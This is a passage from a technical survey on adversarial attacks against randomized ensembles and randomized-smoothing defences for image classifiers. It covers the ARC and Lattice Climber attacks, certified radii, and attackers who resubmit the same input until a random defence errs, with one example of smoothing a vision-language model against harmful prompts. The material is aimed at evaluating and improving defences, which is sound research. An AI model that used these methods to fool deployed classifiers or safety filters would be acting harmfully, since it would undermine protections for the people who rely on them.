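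3. Add a step in that direction to the change found so far, and rescale the result to use the full budget. If the boundary is within reach, make the step long enough that the rescaled change is certain to fool this member.
4. Keep the new change if it raises the ensemble's probability of error. Otherwise return to the previous one.

In the example above, ARC first moves to (1, 0) and fools the first member. Its next candidate fools the second member but not the first, so ARC rejects it and finishes with an error of one half, the highest possible.

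Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that when the members are linear and all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds an allowed change that fools at least one of them if one exists. They do not prove that it finds the change that fools the most members.

For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current image, takes a limited step and then repeats the calculation. It also keeps changes that leave the error the same. Finding the nearest boundary is slow when there are many classes, but the attack can save time by checking only the few most likely wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, checking four wrong labels instead of all 99 cut the time for 10,000 images from 50 minutes to under four minutes, and measured accuracy barely changed, from 17.32% to 17.45%.

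### The collapse of boosted adversarial training

Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to test two-network ensembles produced by boosted adversarial training. They reproduced the training with five types of network on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Network | Single network, PGD | Random ensemble, loss averaging | Same ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
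| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The ResNet-20 ensemble seemed to be 15 points more robust than a single network under loss averaging, but it was five points less robust under ARC. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. With an attack budget of 4/255, the single network's robust accuracy was 24.33%, while the ensemble's was 35.92% under loss averaging and 19.54% under ARC.

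The ensemble looks worse in the table than it is, because the single networks were attacked with PGD, not ARC. Under ARC, the single ResNet-20 was 42.36% accurate, less than two percentage points above the ensemble. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the selection probability, accuracy under ARC was always highest when the first network was used for every query.

The reported 61.1% accuracy under attack was impossible, which simple arithmetic could have shown without a new attack. The first ResNet-20 answered about 90% of queries, and PGD fooled it on 54.3% of images. The second answered about 10%, and PGD could fool it on every image. An attacker could therefore target the first network on the images where that works and the second on the rest. The ensemble would then err with probability at least 0.9 × 0.543 + 0.1 × 0.457, or about 0.535, so its accuracy under attack could not exceed 46.5%.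 When the first network answered most queries, even attacking it alone reduced accuracy more than loss averaging did.

The same check shows that ARC can miss adversarial examples too. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first network had 49.0% accuracy under ARC and the second had 0%. With the same 90–10 split, the ensemble's accuracy can be at most about 49%, but its measured accuracy under ARC was 52.0%.

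Pinot and colleagues did run the recommended checks on their attack. Doubling the number of steps made no difference, and accuracy fell to zero when they increased the budget. These checks can reveal an attack that hasn't finished optimizing, but not one that optimizes the wrong quantity. The original comparison also somewhat favoured the mixture. The single network scored 0.42 under attack, but the mixture's first member scored 0.46 alone, because they had selected it for robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy. If the second network was as weak as in the later reproduction, the mixture's accuracy could not have exceeded 0.48, so the reported 0.55 was impossible too.

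Averaging the members' predicted probabilities before computing the loss can make a stronger attack than averaging their losses. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MRBoost, independently broke boosted adversarial training this way in 2022. Against BARRE, however, the attack was hardly stronger than averaging the losses and was weaker than ARC.

### Growing a group of fooled members

ARC attacks one member at a time, so it can miss a change that fools several. Suppose the two boundaries in the earlier example are at 0.7 instead of 0.8. They now cross at a distance of 0.99 from the input, just within the budget, so a diagonal move can fool both members. Loss averaging finds this move. ARC first moves to (1, 0), and its next candidate is about (0.39, 0.92), which fools only the second member. It therefore reaches an error of only 1/2, although an error of 1 was possible.

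*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) tested this by varying the angle between two linear boundaries. Loss averaging did better when the members' gradients pointed in similar directions, and ARC did better when they diverged. The paper's own attack combines the strengths of both. An early version of it appeared in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, 2023).

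The lattice in its name is a diagram of which members the attacker can fool together on one input. It contains each group of members for which some allowed change fools exactly that group, and it places larger groups above the smaller ones they contain. For example, an input might have this diagram for four members:

| Level | Groups that one change can fool |
|---|---|
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
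| 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 0 | none |

An attacker always prefers to move up, because adding a member to the group raises the probability of error. A group is maximal if the attacker can't add another member to it. Here the maximal groups are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. For linear members, ARC is guaranteed only to get above level 0.

The Lattice Climber Attack builds a pool of members that one change fools together:

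1. Start with an empty pool and the original input.
2. Add the next member to the pool provisionally, taking the heaviest members first.
3. Search for one change that fools everyone in the pool.
4. If the search succeeds, keep the member and the new change. If not, remove the member and go back to the previous change.
5. Stop after trying every member once.

The search in step 3 minimizes the reverse hinge loss, which *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) used for joint attacks. A member's loss is its margin in favour of the correct label, or 0 if it already errs. Pushing a fooled member further into error therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so the attacker can concentrate on the others. The average loss over the pool is zero exactly when the change fools every member. For linear members this average is convex, so gradient descent with a suitable step size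 and enough steps will find a change that fools them all if one exists.

This guarantees that the attack ends at a maximal group when the ensemble's members are two-class linear classifiers and the settings are suitable. The table compares the three attacks in the two-boundary example.

| Distance to each boundary | Loss averaging | ARC | Lattice Climber | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
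| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A maximal group is not always the best one. In the diagram with four equally weighted members, an attack that tries them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 fools three and reaches an error of 0.75. If it starts with member 4, it can fool only one other member and stops at 0.5. With two members, starting with the more heavily weighted one always gives the best result.

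### Why the best attack is hard to find

Fooling a linear member means satisfying one linear inequality. The attacker looks for a change within the budget that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied inequalities. M two-class members can produce up to 2ᴹ combinations of right and wrong answers, and knowing which pairs of members the attacker can fool together is not enough to determine which larger groups it can fool together.

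Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some allowed change to the input can raise the ensemble's probability of error to a given level, even when the members are equally weighted linear classifiers and there are only two classes. So no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. Perdomo and Singer had earlier proved a similar result and shown that the problem can be solved efficiently when the number of linear members is fixed, because an attacker can examine every region where the members' answers stay the same.

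NP-hardness is therefore not the main obstacle for the small ensembles in these experiments. Eight linear members form only 255 non-empty groups, and checking each is a convex problem that a computer solves quickly. With neural networks, even searching for a change that fools one chosen group can fail, because the networks' boundaries are curved. An attacker also needs only a change that works, so the difficulty of finding the best one doesn't protect an ensemble.

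### Comparing the attacks on CIFAR-10

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues adapted the Lattice Climber to neural networks with several classes. For each member, the attack targets the wrong label with the highest score. Whenever it finds a change to the input that gives a higher probability of error, it keeps that change and resets the pool to the members that now err.

They tested it mainly on ensembles of three, five or eight ResNet-20 networks that other researchers had already trained. The training methods were:

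- ordinary training, with no defence
- ADP, which encourages members to give different probabilities to the wrong labels
- GAL, which pushes the members' gradients in different directions
- DVERGE, which trains members to rely on different fragile features of the images
- independent adversarial training
- DVERGE combined with adversarial training

The figures for these methods, except ordinary training, are averages over three separately trained ensembles. The tests also included five-member ensembles from BARRE and MRBoost. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01 or 0.03 of its range.

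The older attacks had more computing time. The Lattice Climber ran for 50 steps, ARC for up to 200 and loss averaging for up to 500, with five random restarts. For an ensemble of five members, this allowed at most 750 gradient calculations per image for the Lattice Climber, 4,000 for ARC and 12,500 for loss averaging. The table shows selected results at a budget of 0.03. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

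| Members | Ordinary images | Loss averaging | ARC | Lattice Climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, ADP | 89.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 3, GAL | 87.1% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 8, GAL | 89.7% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| 3, DVERGE | 89.8% | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 8, DVERGE | 88.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 3, adversarial training | 77.3% | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| 8, adversarial training | 77.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
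| 5, DVERGE with adversarial training | 84.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| 5, MRBoost | 73.7% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 41.5% |
| 5, BARRE | 76.3% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

A weak attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. The three DVERGE members would seem nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks if evaluated by loss averaging, but the Lattice Climber reduces their accuracy to 1.9%. Because the three members have equal weight, each image that at least one of them classifies correctly counts as at least a third of a correct answer. At least one member was therefore right on at most 5.7% of images, so on at least 94% of images, a single change to the image fooled all three.

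This is surprising because DVERGE members resist one another's attacks well. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 experiments, each of three DVERGE networks correctly classified about 87% of the images altered to fool another. But a random ensemble needs there to be no change that fools several members, and this test cannot show that because it uses only changes built to fool a single member.

Loss averaging remained the strongest attack on all three sizes of ADP ensemble at this budget. ADP doesn't force its members' gradients to differ, so one direction probably works against all the members, and an attack on all of them at once succeeds. Loss averaging was also much stronger than the other attacks against eight GAL members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues suggest that these members differ close to the original image but share weaknesses farther away, which an attack on all of them can reach if it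 runs long enough.

The Lattice Climber's advantage over ARC was more consistent on the ensembles that used adversarial training, BARRE or MRBoost. At a budget of 0.03, the Lattice Climber lowered their accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than ARC did, and by at least 3.8 points more in every case. These are the ensembles a designer would seriously consider, so this difference matters more than the large variations among the weak ones. But the ranking of the attacks depends on how the members were trained, so a single attack isn't enough to measure a random ensemble's robustness.

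### Comparison with one well-trained network

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that the robustness of a random ensemble depends largely on that of its members and often only matches that of a single network. As an example, they compare the BARRE ensemble with a single ResNet-20 from Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper. The ensemble of five networks scores 46.1% under the Lattice Climber, close to the single network's 45.66% under PGD.

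This comparison is unfair to the ensemble, because the single network faced a weaker attack, though at a slightly larger budget (8/255 instead of 0.03). BARRE's first member is a better baseline. At 8/255 it kept 41.99% accuracy under ARC, while the five-member ensemble kept 48.05% under the original ARC and 47.35% under a version that takes the members in random order. At the 0.03 budget, the Lattice Climber lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 3.8 points more than ARC did. If the difference is the same at 8/255, the ensemble would keep about 44%, roughly two points more than its first member. This estimate is rough, and the real advantage would be larger if the Lattice Climber also found input changes that fool the first member and that ARC missed.

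Adding more members to the ensemble improves robustness only a little. When the members were adversarially trained independently, going from three to eight raised accuracy under the Lattice Climber attack from 42.4% to 44.3%. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's earlier tests, which limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, a random choice among eight such networks was less than three percentage points more robust than a single network.

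Training against stronger attacks has not solved the problem either. Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to generate BARRE's training examples. The resulting ensemble resisted attacks on its training images better than the usual version, but did much worse on new images. They suspect that what a network learns from ARC's examples doesn't carry over to other images, so BARRE trains with an averaging attack even though ARC is better for testing.

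## Voting over many noisy runs of one model

A designer can turn a single network into an ensemble by adding fresh random noise to the input on each run. Each possible noise pattern then acts as a separate member. Answering from one noisy run follows the random member rule, and returning the most common answer over many runs is a vote.

As with repeated draws from an ensemble, the vote becomes more predictable as the number of runs grows. With enough runs, the system is in effect a fixed rule that returns the label the network is most likely to give under noise. An attacker who knows the network and the amount of noise can work out that label in advance, so the randomness no longer hides anything and serves only to compute the answer. Averaging over noise also smooths out abrupt changes in the network's answers, which makes it possible to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter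 the vote.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard form of this proof. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

The noise is an independent normal random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, added to each pixel value. Other researchers had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it.

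Suppose f returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and returns no other label with probability above p_B. Then g returns A at every input within a straight-line distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. R is the certified radius. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

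The two-class proof has four steps:

1. An attacker who moves x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d.
2. Many classifiers return A with probability p_A on the original cloud. The one that returns A least often on the moved cloud is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the move. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.
3. That classifier returns A on the moved cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), so every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.
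4. This probability is above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require more information about f, because the vote of the linear classifier in step 2 changes just beyond R.

Step 3 also limits the damage an attack can do to a single noisy run, so we can compare the random rule directly with the vote. In the table, A is the correct label, σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.9.

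| Distance moved | One noisy run: lowest possible accuracy | Vote over unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | right |
| 0.3 | 75% | right |
| 0.6 | 53% | right |
| 0.7 | 45% | may be wrong |
| 1.0 | 24% | may be wrong |

The pattern is the same as with the five members in the introduction.

### Predicting, certifying and abstaining

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a limited number of runs. They answer a query as follows:

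1. Run the network on n noisy copies of the input and count the labels.
2. Take the two most common labels and calculate how often chance alone would produce a lead this large if both were equally likely.
3. If that probability is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise abstain.

The failure probability α limits the chance of returning a label other than g(x), whether or not g(x) is correct. If 100 runs are split between two labels and α is 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67 votes to be returned.

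On ImageNet with σ at 0.25 and the same α, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate considerably, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the top two labels close to a tie. The system then abstains even though the smoothed classifier is still right. If staff review every abstention, the attacker can at least create a lot of work for them.

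Certifying an answer takes more runs:

1. Use a small number of runs, such as 100, to guess the most likely label.
2. Run the network on a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how often the guessed label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

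The guess needs its own runs because the label that wins in a sample tends to look more probable there than it is. Step 4 treats all the remaining probability as belonging to one other label, so the procedure abstains whenever no label has more than half. For the earlier cat photograph, with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the theorem gives a radius of about 0.03 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure would not certify any radius.

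Both procedures, like the random member rule, assume that the attacker cannot predict the random draws.

### Why larger radii need more runs

Suppose 100 runs all return the same label. The true p_A could still be below 1. If it were p, all 100 would agree with probability p¹⁰⁰, so the lower bound on p_A at a failure probability of 0.001 is the p for which p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001, which is 0.933. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.50 = 0.75.

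With n runs, the certified radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a classifier that gives the same label everywhere and so has an infinite true radius.

| Runs, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds less to the radius than the one before, because a slightly larger radius requires ruling out much rarer failures. A radius of 2 would take about 218,000 agreeing runs.

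When the runs disagree, using more runs gives a more precise estimate of the top label's probability. If 90 of 100 runs return the top label, the lower bound on that probability is only about 0.775, and the certified radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 runs do, the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if the probability were known to be 0.9.

The other way to certify larger radii is to add more noise, but this makes images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to limit this effect. For each radius, their ImageNet results give the best noise level they tried and its certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which the procedure returns the correct label with at least that radius.

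| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The same type of network without noise is about 76% accurate. A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change across its full range, or 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 runs took 110 seconds, while answering a query with 100 runs took 0.15 seconds. A designer can therefore certify a test set in advance and use far fewer runs once the model is in use, though it will then abstain more often.

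Later work suggests that smaller samples are often good enough. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. They kept a harmful prompt fixed, added noise to the image, had a second model label each response harmful or harmless, and took a vote over the labels. With 100 runs, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 runs and half the radius from 10,000. On four GPUs, 100 runs took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. The certificates cover only changes to the image, so an attacker could still rewrite the prompt.

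### When restoring accuracy removes the protection

Many defences apply a random change to each input, such as a rotation, a crop or added noise, in the hope of disrupting attacks. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that these defences work only by making the model's answers vary. This variation lowers accuracy, so designers either vote over many runs or train the network to ignore the random changes, and both steps remove the protection.

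Their example has two equally common classes, −1 and +1. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 that is centred on its class. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. The defence goes through four stages:

1. With no defence, the classifier answers +1 when the input is positive.
2. The defender adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input but leaves the classifier as it was.
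3. The defender retrains the classifier on the altered inputs. This moves its boundary from 0 to 1, to allow for the average shift.
4. The defender takes a majority vote over many runs of the retrained classifier.

At stage 4, each run receives the original input plus noise that is now centred on zero. More than half of the runs come out positive exactly when the input is positive, so the vote gives the same answers as the undefended classifier.

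The appendix to the paper calculates the accuracy at each stage and the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack, which is how Gao and colleagues measure robustness. The last column follows from the same formulas and counts every input.

| Stage | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
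| 2. Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| 3. Retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| 4. Retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column shows the trade-off, which Gao and colleagues prove for this setting. The more often the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one, the smaller the share of its correct answers that survive attack. The last column stays the same throughout, so the defence at stage 2 is no better under attack than no defence. It looks more robust only because it gave fewer correct answers before the attack, which makes the surviving share larger.

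The exact tie depends on the budget of 1. With a budget of 0.5, the vote is right on 69% of attacked inputs, and one run of the retrained classifier is right on 64%. With a budget of 1.5, the figures are 31% and 36%. As in the earlier examples, the random rule does better only when the attacker can make the vote wrong on most inputs.

Voting can also do more for a neural network than it does in this example. The undefended classifier here is linear, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier always returns the same classifier. A network's boundary is curved, so smoothing can move the boundary away from an input and make the vote more robust than the original network.

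Gao and colleagues tested whether random changes to the input disrupt ordinary attacks. Modest randomness did little to stop them, because an ordinary attack averages it out over many small steps. PGD with 50 steps succeeded on every ImageNet image against random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, without averaging over rotations. Against another defence, which votes over 30 random crops of each image, an attack that used one crop per step succeeded 99% of the time. It needed a thirtieth of the gradient calculations used by the attack that first broke that defence.

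Explicit averaging did help the attack when the noise was stronger. Against smoothing with σ = 0.5, an attack aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded 40.3% of the time when it averaged ten noisy gradients at each of 100 steps. It succeeded 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps without averaging.

They then tested the trade-off on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a network with 96.9% accuracy and a vote over 500 runs. One defence was BaRT, which applies several random transformations in a row. Training the network on transformed images raised its accuracy under this defence above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.3 or more, the targeted attack almost never succeeded before such training but succeeded much more often after it.

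These results fit the theory, but the true effect is probably smaller. The attack did not average over random draws, so it may have been weak against the untrained network, whose answers varied most. The experiment also used voting both before and after training, so it shows the effect of training, not of voting.

The successful attacks do not contradict the certificates. Gao and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel value by 8/255, which on a standard ImageNet image can add up to a straight-line distance of about 12. The radii that Cohen and colleagues certified were mostly below 3. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, treats randomized smoothing as an exception because it remains an effective way to certify a decision.

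### Smoothing an ensemble

Smoothing works with any base classifier, including an ensemble. With an ensemble, the system votes twice. The members first combine their answers on each noisy copy of the input, and the system then returns the most common result across all the copies.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the input, so every run uses a slightly different network. The paper proves a PAC-Bayes bound on the vote's error on future inputs that holds even if an attacker moves each input within a certified radius. The PAC-Bayes guarantees described earlier cover only unaltered inputs.

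Both the bound and the radius improve when the network's layers stretch their inputs less, other things being equal. Jin and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that discourages stretching. The penalty increased training time by at most 3.3% and modestly increased the certified radii on four image data sets. They compared votes with and without the penalty, so the experiment does not show whether noise on the weights helps.

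Their formula also gives a smaller radius than necessary. For two classes, with σ at 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.9, it gives 0.51. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives 0.64 for the same vote, which it covers because it allows the base classifier to be random.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, compare ways of combining the members. They trained ensembles of five networks on noisy images, either with the same noise level for all members or with a different level for each. They tested the majority vote and two other combining rules:

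- **Median:** the members' probabilities are points in space, and the rule uses the point with the smallest total distance to them. One extreme member has little influence on it.
- **Weighted average:** members with higher certified accuracy on separate data get more weight.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one smoothed network and three of the ensembles.

| σ | Radius | One network | Majority, varied noise | Median, same noise | Weighted, varied noise |
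|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 37% | 46% | **51%** | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 22% | 35% | 31% | **36%** |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 15% | 24% | **25%** | 23% |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 9% | **17%** | 16% | 14% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% | 17% | 16% | **20%** |

No combining rule is best at every noise level and radius. Sadig and colleagues conclude that the median works best when the members are confident and agree, and the weighted average when noise makes them less certain. But many of the differences are only one or two percentage points, and part of the pattern comes from how the members were trained. At σ = 1 and a radius of 1, varying the noise between members raised accuracy from 15% to 20% with the weighted average and from 16% to 18% with the median, so the weighted average was ahead only when the noise varied.

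Every ensemble in the table beat the single network by 5 to 14 points. Running five networks took about five times as long, and one larger network might have done just as well with the same computation.

### Does a certificate mean security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people read too much into certificates. A certified radius is a distance within which the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. Suppose a classifier ignores its input and returns "ordinary mail" with probability 0.75. With σ at 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of 0.34 for every message, including spam.

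An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, but for the wrong label. Researchers avoid this problem when they report certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, whereas a deployed system does not know the correct labels of its inputs.

A certificate also covers only changes that are small in straight-line distance, and even a small rotation can move an image a long way by that measure. The guarantee can be very weak even for changes to individual pixels. On a standard ImageNet image, a radius of 0.5 covers every possible combination of pixel changes only if no pixel value moves by more than about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

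Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker, since a radius shows where searching is pointless. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections.

The mathematical guarantee holds despite these objections, and it is more useful in deployment than they imply. Suppose a system receives an altered image and certifies its answer with a radius of 0.5. If the attacker moved the original by less than 0.5, the original lies within the certified radius of the altered image. Unless the certificate is one of the rare failures that α allows, the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label, so any error would have occurred without the attack.

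Certified accuracy also complements robust accuracy, which can be too optimistic, by giving a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the radius. Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, so the smoothed classifier's adversarial risk is at most about 51%. The margin of error is roughly four points because they certified only 500 images.

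## Measuring success when the attacker can try again

Adversarial risk measures the chance of an error when the attacker gets one attempt per input. But someone trying to log in as another person can often try again, and needs only one error to succeed. Resubmitting the same input can change the answer only under a random rule, because it makes a new draw each time.

If each attempt independently causes an error with probability q, the attacker fails only when all N attempts fail. The probability of at least one error is therefore

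1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then at q = 0.1 the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. Even at q = 0.01, the chance passes one half after 69 attempts.

The results for the five-member ensemble in the introduction change when the attacker keeps submitting the same altered input. The table gives the probability of at least one error across these attempts.

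| Members fooled | Fixed majority, any number of tries | Random member, one try | Two tries | Five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 96% | 99.97% |

When two of the five members are fooled, the majority vote never errs, but the random rule has a 92% chance of erring at least once in five tries. When three are fooled, the majority vote always errs, and the random rule's advantage shrinks from 40 percentage points on one try to 1 point over five tries.

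One extra attempt can reverse a comparison between the two rules. When the attacker could fool three of the five members on 70% of inputs and two on the rest, the random rule had a risk of 0.54, against 0.70 for the majority. With two attempts, the random rule's risk rises to 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.78. The majority's risk stays at 0.70 because a white-box attacker already used the worst change on the first attempt.

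The same happens in the earlier comparison with a single network. Choosing between two networks with a fair coin gave a risk of 0.38, while using only the better one gave 0.40. A second attempt raises the 0.38 to at least 0.42, so the better network alone is then safer.

If an attacker has unlimited attempts, the random rule eventually errs on every input where some allowed change makes at least one member err. A vote over the same members can err on a changed input only if at least one member does, so any vote is at least as safe as the random rule against this attacker.

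### Repeating the same input

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker in the paper submits the same input many times and sees only the returned labels. This threat model applies when queries take few resources and carry little risk, and a single error is very valuable to the attacker.

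They say that a random classifier is "always more vulnerable" to this attacker than a deterministic one. Their proof compares a random classifier with a version of itself that makes its random draw once and reuses it. On the first attempt, the two have the same average accuracy. Over N attempts, the random version's chance of answering correctly every time falls from p to pᴺ, while the fixed version repeats its first answer, so its chance stays at p. This proves the claim on average, but not for every input or against every fixed rule. If three of five members are fooled, for example, the majority vote is always wrong, while the random rule still has some chance of answering correctly every time, however many attempts the attacker makes.

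They tested the idea on randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups of n, and treated the most common label in each group as one answer. They then used each image's share of wrong answers to calculate how accuracy would fall with repeated attempts. The fixed version used the same noise for every prediction, so its accuracy stayed level. The random version did worse at every n they tried, including the usual 100.

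Repetition helps an attacker more when the vote is close. If each run is right with probability 0.6, an attacker who submits the same input ten times to a 25-run vote has an 81% chance of getting at least one error. If that probability rises to 0.9, the vote errs about once in six million submissions. An attacker would therefore first alter the input to bring the vote close to a tie.

The failure probability α in Cohen and colleagues' procedure also applies to each query separately. At α = 0.001, an attacker who submits 1,000 queries could have a chance as high as 63% of getting at least one label that differs from the smoothed classifier's true answer.

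### Making a random defence deterministic

Lucas and colleagues then asked whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker who optimizes the input. They took three published defences and made each one deterministic by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so it always added the same noise. They attacked both versions of each defence with PGD on CIFAR-10.

- **Randomized smoothing:** the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five noisy copies.
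- **An energy-based model:** this defence adds noise to the input, then adjusts the input to look more like the training data. The two versions were nearly identical.
- **DiffPure:** this defence adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The original had 88% accuracy under attack. With one fixed noise pattern accuracy was 67%, with two patterns used in turn it was 83%, and with three it matched the original.

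Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from the averaging or denoising, which a deterministic system can also do. Their conclusion fits the first two defences well. But fixing the noise in DiffPure lowered its robustness by 21 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the conversion does not reduce it.

The original DiffPure's accuracy under attack was probably much lower than 88%, because the attack used to measure it handled DiffPure's changing noise poorly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected errors in how earlier attacks calculated gradients through the denoising steps. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, even when they counted only one run per image.

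Fixing the noise also invalidates the smoothing certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor an input to it. Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the noise made almost no difference in their attacks, but a stronger attack might exploit that knowledge.

On the other hand, a deterministic defence is easier to check. Lucas and colleagues searched small slices of the space around each image on a grid and compared the results with PGD's. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any of their methods found. On a network with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, a single PGD run found 63% of such images and the grid search found 95%. The defence evidently made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. With a randomised defence, the same point can get a different label each time, which makes a grid search much harder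 to interpret.

### Why average error is not enough

The repeated-attempt formula applies to one input at a time. Applying it to the average error for a whole data set can badly overestimate the attacker's success, because errors are usually concentrated on some inputs.

Figures in *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) show this for DiffPure. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a single run was correct 91.0% of the time on average. All ten runs were correct on 76.6% of the images, compared with the 39% expected if every image had the same 9.0% chance of error. Still, an attacker with ten tries could get an error on nearly a quarter of the images without changing them.

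Testing each input once cannot show how concentrated the errors are. Suppose a random classifier errs with probability 0.1 on every input, while a fixed one always errs on a tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Both are about 90% accurate when each input is tested once. After ten attempts on each input, an attacker will have fooled the random classifier on about 65% of inputs and the fixed one on 10%.

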